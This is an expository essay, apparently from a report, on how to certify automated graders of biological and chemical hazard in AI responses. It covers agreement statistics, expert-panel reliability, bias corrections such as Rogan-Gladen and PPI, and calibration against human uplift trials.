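Suppose a panel scores three responses 4, 7 and 10 for danger, and a grader scores them 2, 5 and 8. Both rank the responses in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. The grader's mean absolute error is 2 points, and the ICC is 0.82. With a threshold of 7, the panel would flag two responses and the grader only one. A grader that scored every response 2 points too high would have the same mean absolute error but could flag too many responses instead of too few, so the certifier also needs the average signed difference, or offset.

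### When hazards are rare

If a panel judges 20 of 1,000 responses hazardous, and a grader flags 10 of those and 10 harmless ones, the grader misses half the hazards but still agrees with the panel on 980 responses, or 98%. Chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608, so kappa is 0.0192 / 0.0392, or about 0.49.

The table compares it with a grader that flags nothing and one that has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

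| Grader | Hazards caught | False alarms | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 of 20 | 0 | 98% | 0 |
| The grader above | 10 of 20 | 10 | 98% | 0.49 |
| 95% sensitivity and specificity | 19 of 20 | 49 | 95% | 0.41 |

The first two graders have the same percentage agreement but different kappas. The third has a lower kappa than the second, although it misses one hazard instead of ten, because kappa gives equal weight to misses and false alarms. Kappa also depends on the mix of responses, and the third grader's would be 0.90 if half the responses were hazardous. Kappa is therefore a useful warning sign, but a certificate should be based on sensitivity and specificity.

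Real tests show the same problem. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, had an AI judge classify the length of 100 chatbot responses. The judge matched the reference label 81% of the time but recognised only 14% of the responses that were too long.

Comparing averages hides even more. In the example, the grader and the panel both flag 20 responses, so their overall rates match. *LabCompiler* (2026), a study of turning laboratory protocols into verifiable steps, has a good design for checking its AI judges. The researchers sampled 30% of responses from every combination of model and category, and two biologists scored each sampled response without knowing the model or the judges' scores. But the paper reports the difference between the experts' and judges' averages, which ranged from −1.6 to +1.8 percentage points, and large errors on individual responses could cancel out in those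 averages.

The number of levels on the scale also changes the result. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) tested an AI grader on school science answers. Its accuracy fell from 76% with two levels to 57% with five, and its kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34. Some researchers use a weighted kappa on longer scales, which gives partial credit for near misses. This makes sense for essay marks, but if level 2 is harmless and level 3 is hazardous, it gives partial credit for the most important error, which is confusing the two.

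### The expert calibration in FUSE

The most detailed public comparison of this kind for chemical and biological hazards is in *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave two kinds of score out of 100. The defence score measures how well a model resisted an attacker over a five-turn conversation (higher is safer). The harm score measures how usable a hazardous response is (higher is more dangerous). Three experts in chemical and biological safety independently scored 50 conversations and 50 responses without seeing the model's name or the judge's score.

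| | Defence | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of a single expert (ICC) | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Rank correlation, judge with expert average | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| ICC, judge with expert average | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Average expert score | 58.7 | 42.0 |
| Average judge score | 82.5 | 60.4 |
| Offset | +23.8 | +18.4 |

The judge scored both defence and harm too high. Its defence scores made models look more resistant than the experts thought they were, so a regulator relying on them might approve a model that gives in under pressure. Its harm scores made responses look more dangerous than they were, which would lead to unnecessary restrictions.

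Subtracting the offset from every score would not solve the problem because the offset varies with the severity of the item. The judge's median defence score was only 3.5 points too high for conversations that most experts called safe, but 46 points too high for those they called unsafe. Subtracting 23.8 points would still leave the typical unsafe conversation overrated by about 22 points and would leave the typical safe one underrated by about 20. The harm scores have the reverse pattern. The judge gave the worst content suitably high harm scores but did not separate it well from milder content, with a median offset of 31.7 points on responses that the experts considered safe and 2.3 on those they considered unsafe.

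Experts who disagree produce a noisy average, and no grader can match noise. The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much of the gap this explains. If one expert has reliability *r*, the average of *k* experts has reliability

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For harm, *r* is 0.853 and *k* is 3, so *R* is 2.559 / 2.706, or 0.946. A grader that tracked the true scores perfectly would have a correlation with the panel's average of about the square root of *R*, 0.97. The judge's correlation was 0.63, so disagreement among the experts accounts for about 0.03 of its 0.37 shortfall from a perfect correlation. These figures are approximate because the formula is for ordinary correlations and Jin and colleagues report rank correlations. But even with the lowest ceiling and the highest judge correlation in the 95% confidence intervals, the ceiling is 0.95 and the judge's correlation is 0.79.

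A judge can track expert consensus more closely than the experts track each other, because an average of three experts is less noisy than any one of them. Jin and colleagues write that it cannot, but they are right to use the judge to rank models and not to measure absolute risk. A certificate with a threshold needs absolute scores, so this judge would not qualify.

### What RAND's studies can support

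The US research organisation RAND has tested automated graders on biology in two studies. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used an automated grader to score 11 models on questions about laboratory techniques. They reported that the grader seemed to reach "parity with human experts", but called this result preliminary and asked for a more rigorous study of the grader's accuracy.

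*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) includes two biology tests of automated graders. The first used 48 questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 points that an answer should contain. Mistral-7B, an older open model, wrote the answers. Three biologists with doctorates graded each answer, and the researchers treated the average grade as the correct one. The second was an agent task in which AI models tried to order a DNA sequence through a supplier's software. Seven models made ten attempts each, and a single expert graded each attempt from 0 to 6.

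The researchers compared several ways of instructing the grader. The table shows the normalised mean absolute error for some of them.

| Method | 48 questions, GPT-4.1 | 48 questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Agent task, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with the whole rubric | 0.120 | 0.263 | 0.038 |
| A separate prompt for each rubric item | 0.144 | 0.155 | 0.086 |
| A rubric that an AI model has rewritten | 0.129 | 0.258 | 0.133 |
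| Automatic tuning on synthetic examples | 0.122 | 0.251 | 0.188 |

The simplest method worked best for GPT-4.1, while the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku did much better when it checked one item at a time. The differences between methods for GPT-4.1 on the 48 questions are small compared with the uncertainty. GPT-4.1's best result was an error of 0.120, with a 95% interval of 0.086 to 0.163.

The last figure in the table is for the agent task with automatic tuning, where four of the five models had an error of exactly 0.188. This would happen if all four gave every attempt the same score, although the report does not provide the individual scores. If they did, a grader that ignored the attempts would have had an average error of less than a fifth of the scale. Mean absolute error can make a useless grader look accurate when most items deserve similar scores, much as percentage agreement does when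 hazards are rare.

Dev and colleagues also asked three research assistants, who had taken no biology beyond the introductory college level, to grade the 48 answers. Their average error was 0.187. In the most cautious analysis, which allowed for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's error was 1.5 percentage points lower than the assistants', which was not statistically significant. The standard error was 2.1 points, so the data are compatible with GPT-4.1 being anywhere from nearly 6 points better to nearly 3 points worse. The researchers calculated that their study was big enough to detect only a difference of about 8 points or more. They describe the grader's accuracy as equivalent to that of the non-experts, but the study was too small to establish this.

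It is also telling that people who knew little biology did fairly well, because checking whether an answer contains the points on a list takes much less expertise than judging whether the answer is dangerous. A grader that checks the list accurately could still misjudge the danger.

Small studies of agreement with experts are useful for choosing a method and catching gross failures. They give reasonable grounds for trying a single prompt first, and for testing a more elaborate one before trusting it. They can't show that a grader's miss rate is low. Even a perfect record on 48 hazardous items would be consistent with a miss rate of about 6%, and an average error doesn't show how many items fell on the wrong side of a threshold. In the agent task, only one expert graded each attempt, so the grader's mistakes can't be separated from that expert's.

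Because the models in these studies are old, GPT-4o-mini's poor showing in FUSE does not mean that a current model would do as badly, and GPT-4.1's better showing at RAND does not mean that it could grade current models. Their answers are likely to be fluent and mostly correct, with errors that are harder to spot than Mistral-7B's. Old questions may also limit the conclusions. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in another RAND report, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, that many tasks in the benchmarks are no longer informative and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones. A certifier should therefore collect fresh responses from current models and include many difficult questions.

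### Correcting a grader's reported rate

An imperfect grader can still produce a good estimate of how often a model gives hazardous answers, as long as experts label some of the answers too. Let *s* be the grader's sensitivity, *c* its specificity and *θ* the true share of hazardous answers. The share that the grader flags, *p*, consists of correct flags and false alarms:

*p* = *θs* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *c*)

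Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

*θ* = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures how far the grader's rate differs from the experts' rate on the labelled answers, then subtracts that difference from the grader's rate on the unlabelled answers. A refinement, PPI++, gives the grader's information only partial weight, set to make the estimate as precise as possible.

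Suppose a grader flags 900 of 10,000 answers, or 9%. Experts label another 500 randomly chosen answers from the same model and find that 18 are hazardous. The grader flags 16 of those 18 and 24 of the 482 harmless ones, so its sensitivity is 88.9% and its specificity is 95.0%.

| Estimate | Hazardous share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, uncorrected | 9.0% | 0.3 points |
| Experts' 500 labels alone | 3.6% | 0.8 points |
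| Rogan-Gladen | 4.8% | 1.2 points |
| PPI | 4.6% | 1.0 points |
| PPI++ | 3.9% | 0.7 points |

The uncorrected rate looks the most precise but is about twice as high as the others. The two simpler corrections remove the bias but are less precise than using the 500 expert labels alone. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked out when the Rogan-Gladen correction beats using the same labels for a direct estimate. For a grader with 95% sensitivity and specificity, the true rate must be between about 6% and 94%. With 99% for both, the lower limit falls to about 1%. The correction is therefore least helpful for rare hazards, even though a certifier might particularly want it for those.

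Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference (PPI) is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. Their analysis assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of all the answers. A sealed test set violates this assumption because the certifier adds extra hazards and look-alikes. Lee and colleagues showed that PPI is then biased, while Rogan-Gladen is not, provided that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the test set as on the full set of answers.

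An AI judge's error rates may differ from one model's answers to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested AI judges on two models' answers to general biology questions. He used Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and is the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula. One judge had a *J* of 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3. Dividing by 0.18 magnifies any error in the numerator more than fivefold. In one comparison between the two models, using error rates measured on only one of them led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

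Researchers sometimes have to reuse error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to 65,704 pairs of items from peer reviews, using error rates from 164 labelled pairs, and describes part of the transfer as "plausible but untested". For a hazard grader, the certifier should test the transfer by having experts label a random sample of answers from each new model. The certifier could also use that sample for PPI++, and would need Rogan-Gladen only when fresh labels are unavailable.

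These methods can correct an estimate that 9% of a model's answers are hazardous, but they don't change individual verdicts. If a live filter misses a dangerous message, the message will still reach the user.

### How many experts, and what to do when they disagree

The right size for a panel depends on how much its members disagree, and agreement on open-ended marking varies widely. *Modeling and Analyzing Scorer Preferences* cites a weighted kappa of 0.88 between human scorers on reading comprehension questions and a kappa of 0.083 on open-ended mathematics.

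Rearranging the Spearman-Brown formula gives the number of experts needed for a chosen reliability:

*k* = *R*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *R*))

Two experts would be enough for a reliability of 0.9 on the overall harm score in FUSE. Part of that score measures innovation, which is how far a response goes beyond publicly documented information. The average of all three experts had a reliability of only 0.71 on innovation, which implies about 0.45 for a single expert, so it would take 11 experts to reach 0.9. This is a problem because a hazard grader's most important task is to recognise help that goes beyond public sources.

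Giving experts better instructions may improve reliability for less money than recruiting eight more. The FUSE experts ranked responses similarly for innovation but used different parts of the scale, with averages of 4.4, 4.1 and 9.8 out of 25. One expert was also stricter than the others overall, scored in steps of five and never gave a harm response full marks on any part. When Jin and colleagues stretched this expert's harm scores to cover the full scale, the reliability of a single expert rose from 0.85 to 0.91. The experts might have achieved a similar improvement by scoring a few practice responses together and discussing their differences.

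The rule for combining the experts' verdicts also affects how accurate a grader appears. Suppose each of three experts independently recognises 90% of hazardous responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A majority vote would catch 97% of the hazardous responses and wrongly flag 0.7% of the harmless ones. Labelling a response hazardous if any expert flags it would catch 99.9%, but it would also mislabel 14% of the harmless responses, and a grader that correctly did not flag those would appear to miss hazards. A sensible compromise is to use the majority verdict but have the experts discuss any response that only one of them flagged.

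An automated grader may do poorly on a task even when experts agree closely on it. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, combined 890 results on AI scoring of children's short answers and found no sign that tasks harder for people were also harder for the models. Some of the easiest tasks for people were the hardest for the models. A certifier therefore can't skip testing a grader on a category just because its experts find that category straightforward.

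### Shared mistakes and the lack of a ground truth

Comparing a grader with a panel of experts works best when they make different mistakes. Suppose 100 responses are truly hazardous and the experts recognise 90 of them. A grader that catches the same 90 will have a measured sensitivity of 100%. A grader that catches the ten the experts missed, but misses ten that they caught, will match 80 of their 90, for a measured sensitivity of 89%. Both graders have a true sensitivity of 90%, but the one that finds nothing the experts missed gets the higher score.

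The grader and the panel are likely to share mistakes. They usually work from the same rubric, so both will overlook a danger that it leaves out. Both may also give too much credit to a confident answer. If the developer tuned the grader on labels from the same experts, or from colleagues with the same training, it may have learned their habits. McCaslin and colleagues warn in their STREAM standard that the way evaluators recruit experts can introduce selection bias. A panel recruited from one laboratory might agree closely because its members share a blind spot.

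A certifier can look for mistakes that the experts and the grader share by using items whose correct label does not depend on opinion, such as the paired answers about Procedure P, one of which has a wrong quantity. The certifier would first confirm in a laboratory that this error makes the procedure fail. If the experts and the grader both miss it, their agreement on similar items is weak evidence that the grader is right. A second panel from another discipline, working without the rubric, could check a sample of the remaining labels.

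A broader objection is that experts' opinions are not a ground truth. Dev and colleagues call human graders the current gold standard but caution that these graders make errors, and suggest that incorrect labels may already prevent their tests from measuring further improvement. The objection will grow stronger as models improve, because when a very capable automated grader disagrees with a panel, the panel may be wrong.

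The certificate covers only the grader's agreement with a named panel. Testing whether the panel's labels predict real harm requires separate trials with human participants. Imperfect labels can still expose a bad grader. The FUSE experts disagreed somewhat, but far too little to explain the judge's low correlation on harm. Replacing the experts with another AI model would make shared mistakes harder to detect, since the two models might have similar training.

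The objection does justify giving experts a chance to correct their labels. A fairer review would mix the responses on which the grader and the experts disagreed with a random sample of those on which they agreed, without telling the experts which are which or showing them the grader's verdicts. Reviewing only the disagreements can only move the labels towards the grader, because nobody re-examines the responses that both got wrong. The certifier would then report the results with both the original and the revised labels.

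### Setting the acceptance rule in advance

A certifier that chooses its measures after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the grader passes. School testing offers a precedent for choosing them beforehand. *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a Texas Education Agency report on automated scoring of state reading and writing tests, reports a check of each question's scoring against a set of performance criteria on a random sample. The scoring system also sends low-confidence responses to human scorers. The automated engine performed poorly on those responses, which the agency took as evidence that the system was picking out the right ones.

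Deng and colleagues ran their grader ten times on each answer and kept only the verdicts on which enough runs agreed. On the five-level scale, tightening that requirement raised accuracy from 59% to 64% but reduced the share of answers the grader handled by itself from 93% to 54%. A hazard grader could defer uncertain cases in the same way, but the certifier would have to limit how many.

For a grader that marks test answers, the rule might look like this, with numbers that are only illustrative:

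1. The average of the panel's scores has a reliability of at least 0.9. If not, the certifier enlarges or retrains the panel before it tests any grader.
2. The grader misses at most 5% of hazardous responses and flags at most 5% of harmless ones, and the upper 95% confidence limits, not just the observed rates, meet these standards. Each category of hazard has its own, looser limit on misses.
3. On responses that the panel places near or beyond the threshold on the dangerous side, the grader's average score is no more than 3 points out of 100 too favourable.
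4. On responses that still divide the panel after discussion, the grader flags at least as many as the middle-ranking expert did.
5. The grader gives the correct order for at least 90% of the pairs in which one version contains a deliberate, tested mistake.
6. The grader defers no more than 10% of responses to people.

The grader has to meet every condition, so a low false-alarm rate can't make up for missed hazards. The certifier also writes down how many times the grader will run on each response, how to combine the results, and how to count refusals and unreadable output. A developer whose grader fails can try again with a new version, but only on new items.

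The grader with 98% agreement would fail the second condition because it missed half the hazards. The expert panel in FUSE would be adequate, since the Spearman-Brown formula puts the reliability of the experts' average scores at 0.97 for defence and 0.95 for harm. The FUSE judge would fail the third condition on defence, because its median defence score for the unsafe conversations was 46 points too favourable.

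## Checking grades against trials with human participants

Nobody can directly test whether an expert panel's labels track real harm, because that would mean helping people build weapons. The closest substitute is an uplift trial, which compares how well people perform with and without AI, using a harmless task that needs similar skills. If the participants who received highly graded answers also did better at the task, a certifier would have some reason to think the grades predict something beyond other people's opinions of a text.

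Researchers have run several trials with human participants, and at least one team stored its participants' conversations with the AI models. Nobody appears to have used those conversations to check a hazard grader.

### From answers to outcomes

Calibration is the match between a grade and the real-world outcome that the grade is supposed to predict. To calibrate a grader on Procedure P, the harmless ten-step protocol, a certifier would take these steps:

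1. Fix the threat model, the task and a physical measure of success, such as the amount of product in the tube.
2. Randomly assign novices to the internet alone or to the internet plus an AI model, and store every conversation.
3. After the trial, have the grader score the answers that each participant received, without any information about who succeeded.
4. Reduce each participant's scores for each step of the procedure to one number.
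5. Use some of the participants to estimate how success depends on that number, then predict the results of the others.
6. Compare the predictions with what happened. If the grades are well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 attempts with a predicted chance of 30% succeed.

The certifier has to choose the number in step 4 before seeing any results. An average would give little weight to one decisive answer among hundreds of trivial ones, while the highest score might belong to an answer that the participant ignored. The answers just before each attempt are probably closest to what the participant relied on.

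The amount of data in a trial is easy to overestimate. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The 77 participants who had AI models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and participants attended about 37 sessions each, so the models wrote roughly 65,000 answers. These answers are not independent observations, just as ten wordings of one test scenario are not. The right unit of analysis is one participant attempting one step, because each of the 77 people either completed a step or didn't.

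A suitable model is a logistic regression with a term for each person:

log(*p*<sub>*ij*</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>*ij*</sub>)) = *a*<sub>*j*</sub> + *bG*<sub>*ij*</sub> + *cX*<sub>*i*</sub> + *u*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *p*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the chance that participant *i* completes step *j*, *a*<sub>*j*</sub> reflects how easy the step is, and *G*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the grade of the answers the participant received about that step. *X*<sub>*i*</sub> is the participant's skill before the trial, and *u*<sub>*i*</sub> covers the remaining differences between people. The certifier mainly wants to know *b*. If *b* is 0.69, each extra point on the grade doubles the odds of success, so one point would raise a 20% chance to 33%. If *b* is close to zero, the grades don't predict success. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compares written responses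 using models with similar terms for participants and questions, which would give a certifier a template.

### Lessons from surrogate endpoints

Even a clearly positive *b* could mislead. Medical researchers have the same problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements such as blood pressure that are used as substitutes because they are quicker to observe than the outcomes patients care about.

Some surrogates have failed badly. People with many irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial took patients in whom the drugs had this effect and randomly assigned them to continue with a drug or take a placebo. Two of the drugs made death more likely, even though they suppressed the extra beats. Of the 755 patients taking either one, 63 died, against 26 of the 743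 taking the matching placebo.

Grades could also correlate with success even if the AI's answers have no effect on it. Suppose a trial has 100 participants, half of them careful and half careless. The careful ones ask good questions, so 80% of them receive highly graded answers, compared with 20% of the careless ones. Whatever answers they receive, 40% of the careful participants and 10% of the careless ones complete the procedure. Then 17 of the 50 people with highly graded answers succeed (34%), compared with 8 of the 50 with poorly graded answers (16%).

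The opposite bias is also possible. People who are stuck may ask the most questions and get the most detailed replies, which would make good answers appear to worsen performance. Controlling for earlier skill in the regression removes these biases only if the researchers measured the kind of skill that matters.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test for surrogates. The treatment has to change both the surrogate and the outcome, and the surrogate has to predict the outcome. Once doctors know the surrogate's value, knowing which treatment a patient received must not improve the prediction. Similarly, once a certifier knows what grades a person's answers received, knowing which AI model wrote them should not help predict how well the person does. If users of model A do better than users of model B at the same grades, A's answers have some useful quality that the grades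 don't measure. They might, for instance, be easier for a beginner to follow.

Testing this requires a trial that randomly assigns participants to models of different strengths, or to one model whose answers researchers have deliberately weakened. Careful people would be equally common in every group, so any difference in success between groups would come from the models. In lessons from the trial published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI, one of the trial's authors considers it straightforward to add another model once a team has recruited its participants. But each added group needs enough people and provides only one more point for comparing grades with success.

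Close agreement with experts does not get round the problem. Let *r*<sub>1</sub> be the correlation between the grader's scores and the experts', and *r*<sub>2</sub> the correlation between the experts' scores and success. The correlation between the grader's scores and success can lie anywhere in the range

*r*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> ± √((1 − *r*<sub>1</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>2</sub>²))

If *r*<sub>1</sub> is 0.95 and *r*<sub>2</sub> is 0.3, this range runs from about 0 to 0.58, so a grader could match the panel almost perfectly and still be unable to predict who succeeds.

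### What the trials found

Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI and biology, ran the trial that Hong and colleagues report. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The participants attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with harmless materials and had a list of goals but no instructions.

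The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). For growing cells, the easiest core task, the success rate was 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without (*P* = 0.059). Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a model they had not planned in advance, and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI as without (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI could therefore have had no effect, or even slightly reduced success, but a fivefold increase is unlikely.

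The participants with AI tended to get further. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of them completed the step, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. But people who used the models more did not do clearly better at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73). Measuring how much text a person receives is therefore a poor substitute for grading the text.

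*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Participants had three days to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five participants with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in four. Specialists helped anyone who got stuck. The control group's results after a second attempt are unclear, because the paper reports one success and then one more but gives the total as three.

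The results on computer-based tasks were much stronger. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 biology novices for eight sets of tasks, the longest allowing up to 13 hours. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47, who could program, typically did one long task each. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times higher with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), a result often quoted as "4.16 times more accurate". Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 0.277, compared with 0.051 for novices without it and 0.222 for experts who had only the internet.

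The exception was a long virology design task, on which participants scored 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without it. Zhang and colleagues think this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, although they also accidentally left out part of the instructions. Text from an AI model may add little for someone who already has the right document.

In a trial that Anthropic ran and reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote protocols that earned 64% of the available marks with AI and 37% with only the internet. Even the best protocols were not fully viable. In an earlier Anthropic trial with Claude Opus 4.5, specialists scored almost twice as high with AI as without it. No public trial appears to have tested whether AI helps trained biologists with laboratory work.

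| Trial | Participants | Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Hong and colleagues | The same | Cell culture only | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Three-day laboratory task, first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer-based biology tasks | about 17% | about 5% |

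The two larger trials used models of the same generation, so newer AI does not explain the difference between the computer and laboratory results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. Even if a grader agreed with experts in giving these models' answers high marks, its grades might lead a certifier to greatly overestimate success in the laboratory.

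Experts also made that mistake. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the main result of the Active Site trial.

| | Success with AI | Success without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists (median) | 40% | 30% |
| 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts (median) | 16% | 8% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 27% | 12% |
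| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The groups are small, so the virologists may not really be worse forecasters than the others. But a certifier would probably recruit people like them to label its test set, and the virologists' estimates of what a novice can do were much too high.

### How much of the failure was in the text

One explanation for the weak laboratory results is that the work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find hard to write down. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits the explanation, since a video can show what healthy cells look like. If manual skill were the only obstacle, no grader of text could predict success well.

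A recent reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, suggests that it was not the only obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND to study the AI group's stored conversations and laboratory notebooks for the task of assembling pieces of DNA, which begins with choosing the pieces and the method on paper.

Of the 77 participants with AI, 60 got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several options that happened to include the right ones. According to the notebooks, 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used the right method. Twelve of the 60 succeeded. Just over half of the 60 therefore used the wrong pieces or the wrong method, so manual skill could not have helped them, and the models often gave wrong advice.

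A grader with a correct gold standard would have given that advice a low score, so it could have predicted some of the failures, but not all of them. Of the 60 participants, 31 were following a wrong plan, and none of them succeeded. The other 29 were following a right one, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. If a grader had sorted the participants perfectly into these two groups, its verdicts would have had a correlation of about 0.52 with success. Doing better would require information about the participants' hands-on work. The 41% may also overstate how often the whole group would have succeeded with a right plan, because Rodriguez and colleagues could not tell whether the people with a wrong plan would have failed at the bench anyway.

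Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so society should not rely on people's inexperience for protection. They also work at SecureBio, whose written tests are more valuable if text is a large part of the problem. The counts from the notebooks are stronger evidence than this general argument, but they cover only one task and one generation of models.

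### Floor effects and the price of a larger trial

A trial can't show much about what helps when hardly anyone in either group completes a task, a problem called a floor effect. Before the Active Site trial, the researchers expected 18.8% of participants to complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, and they recruited enough people to detect that difference. At the success rate they saw in the internet-only group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

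For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub> with the usual two-sided 5% test, the number of people in each group is about

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)) / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²

The table applies this to four cases in which AI doubles the success rate. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, or about $12,400 per participant. The last column assumes the same average cost per participant.

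| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group | Cost of both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | about 430 | $10.7 million |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 | $5.0 million |
| 20% | 40% | about 80 | $2.0 million |
| 30% | 60% | about 40 | $1.0 million |

The larger trials would probably cost less per participant than this, and the smaller ones more, because most of the expense is fixed. According to METR, skilled staff are harder to find than money. The trial took four people more than a year. Trials that could detect small effects would exceed any realistic budget, since detecting a 1.42-fold rise from 6.6% would take about 1,500 people in each group.

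Calibration has its own requirement because the certifier is looking for a slope and not a difference between groups. A standard approximation is

*n* = 7.85 / (*p*(1 − *p*)*b*²)

where *p* is the success rate at an average grade and *b* is the slope for one standard deviation of the grades. Suppose that one standard deviation doubles the odds of success, so that *b* is 0.69. At the AI group's 68.8% success rate on cell culture, the certifier would need about 76 participants, and the group had 77. At 5.2%, the rate for all three core tasks, it would need about 330.

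The term *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at 50%, so a task that about half the participants complete is the most informative for calibration. For measuring uplift, Romero-Severson and colleagues instead recommend a task so hard that almost nobody completes it without AI. The risk, as the later Active Site trial shows, is that almost nobody may complete it with AI either.

Their other recommendation suits both purposes. They would divide the procedure into segments and give every participant working materials at the start of each one, including those who failed the previous segment. Everyone would provide a result for every step, so the certifier could see at which steps good answers matter. In the Active Site trial, by contrast, people had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt to produce the virus, so the later results came from a selected group.

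Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue that people and circumstances vary too much for formal hypothesis tests, and that these studies should aim for rich description. Their own observations support the argument for description. They noticed that instructions from an earlier version of ChatGPT repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none, which no success rate would have revealed. But description alone can't give a certifier a number to attach to a grade.

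### When a rubric scores the outcome

Written tasks avoid much of this expense, but someone has to mark the participants' work, and the marks can have the same faults as the grader's scores. In Anthropic's trials with specialists, the outcome is a score for written work. Suppose a participant pastes an AI model's answer into a plan, and the same grader scores both the answer and the plan. The two scores will agree almost perfectly because the text is the same. If the grader overrates confident prose, it will overrate both, and the correlation will make it seem well calibrated when it isn't.

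This worry is realistic. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, responses from people with AI were about 38 words longer and contained more step-by-step lists. The researchers concluded that many probably included text written by the models. Human markers would not fully solve the problem if they used the grader's rubric.

Physical measurements are much safer to rely on. Hong and colleagues counted living cells and sequenced the DNA that participants had assembled, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. People still had to decide what counted as success. After the trial, but before finding out who was in which group, the researchers lowered the threshold for one task because participants had received too little material to reach the original one. The miscounted DNA choices also show that an apparently factual record can be wrong.

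If a trial has to measure its outcome through written answers, the certifier should have them graded by a second panel of experts with its own rubric. These experts should not have labelled the sealed test set, and they should not know which participants had access to AI. Questions with a single checkable answer are better than written answers graded by a panel.

### Harmless tasks and newer models

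Trials must use harmless tasks for ethical and safety reasons. Hong and colleagues also chose unrelated materials for different tasks so that nobody could combine the products. This makes the trials a poor match for a hazard grader, because a good one should give all the harmless answers low scores. The certifier would have to calibrate the part of the rubric that measures how complete and correct the instructions are, then check separately that this part works the same way on hazardous text. Versions of one answer that differ only in the name of the organism would help with that check.

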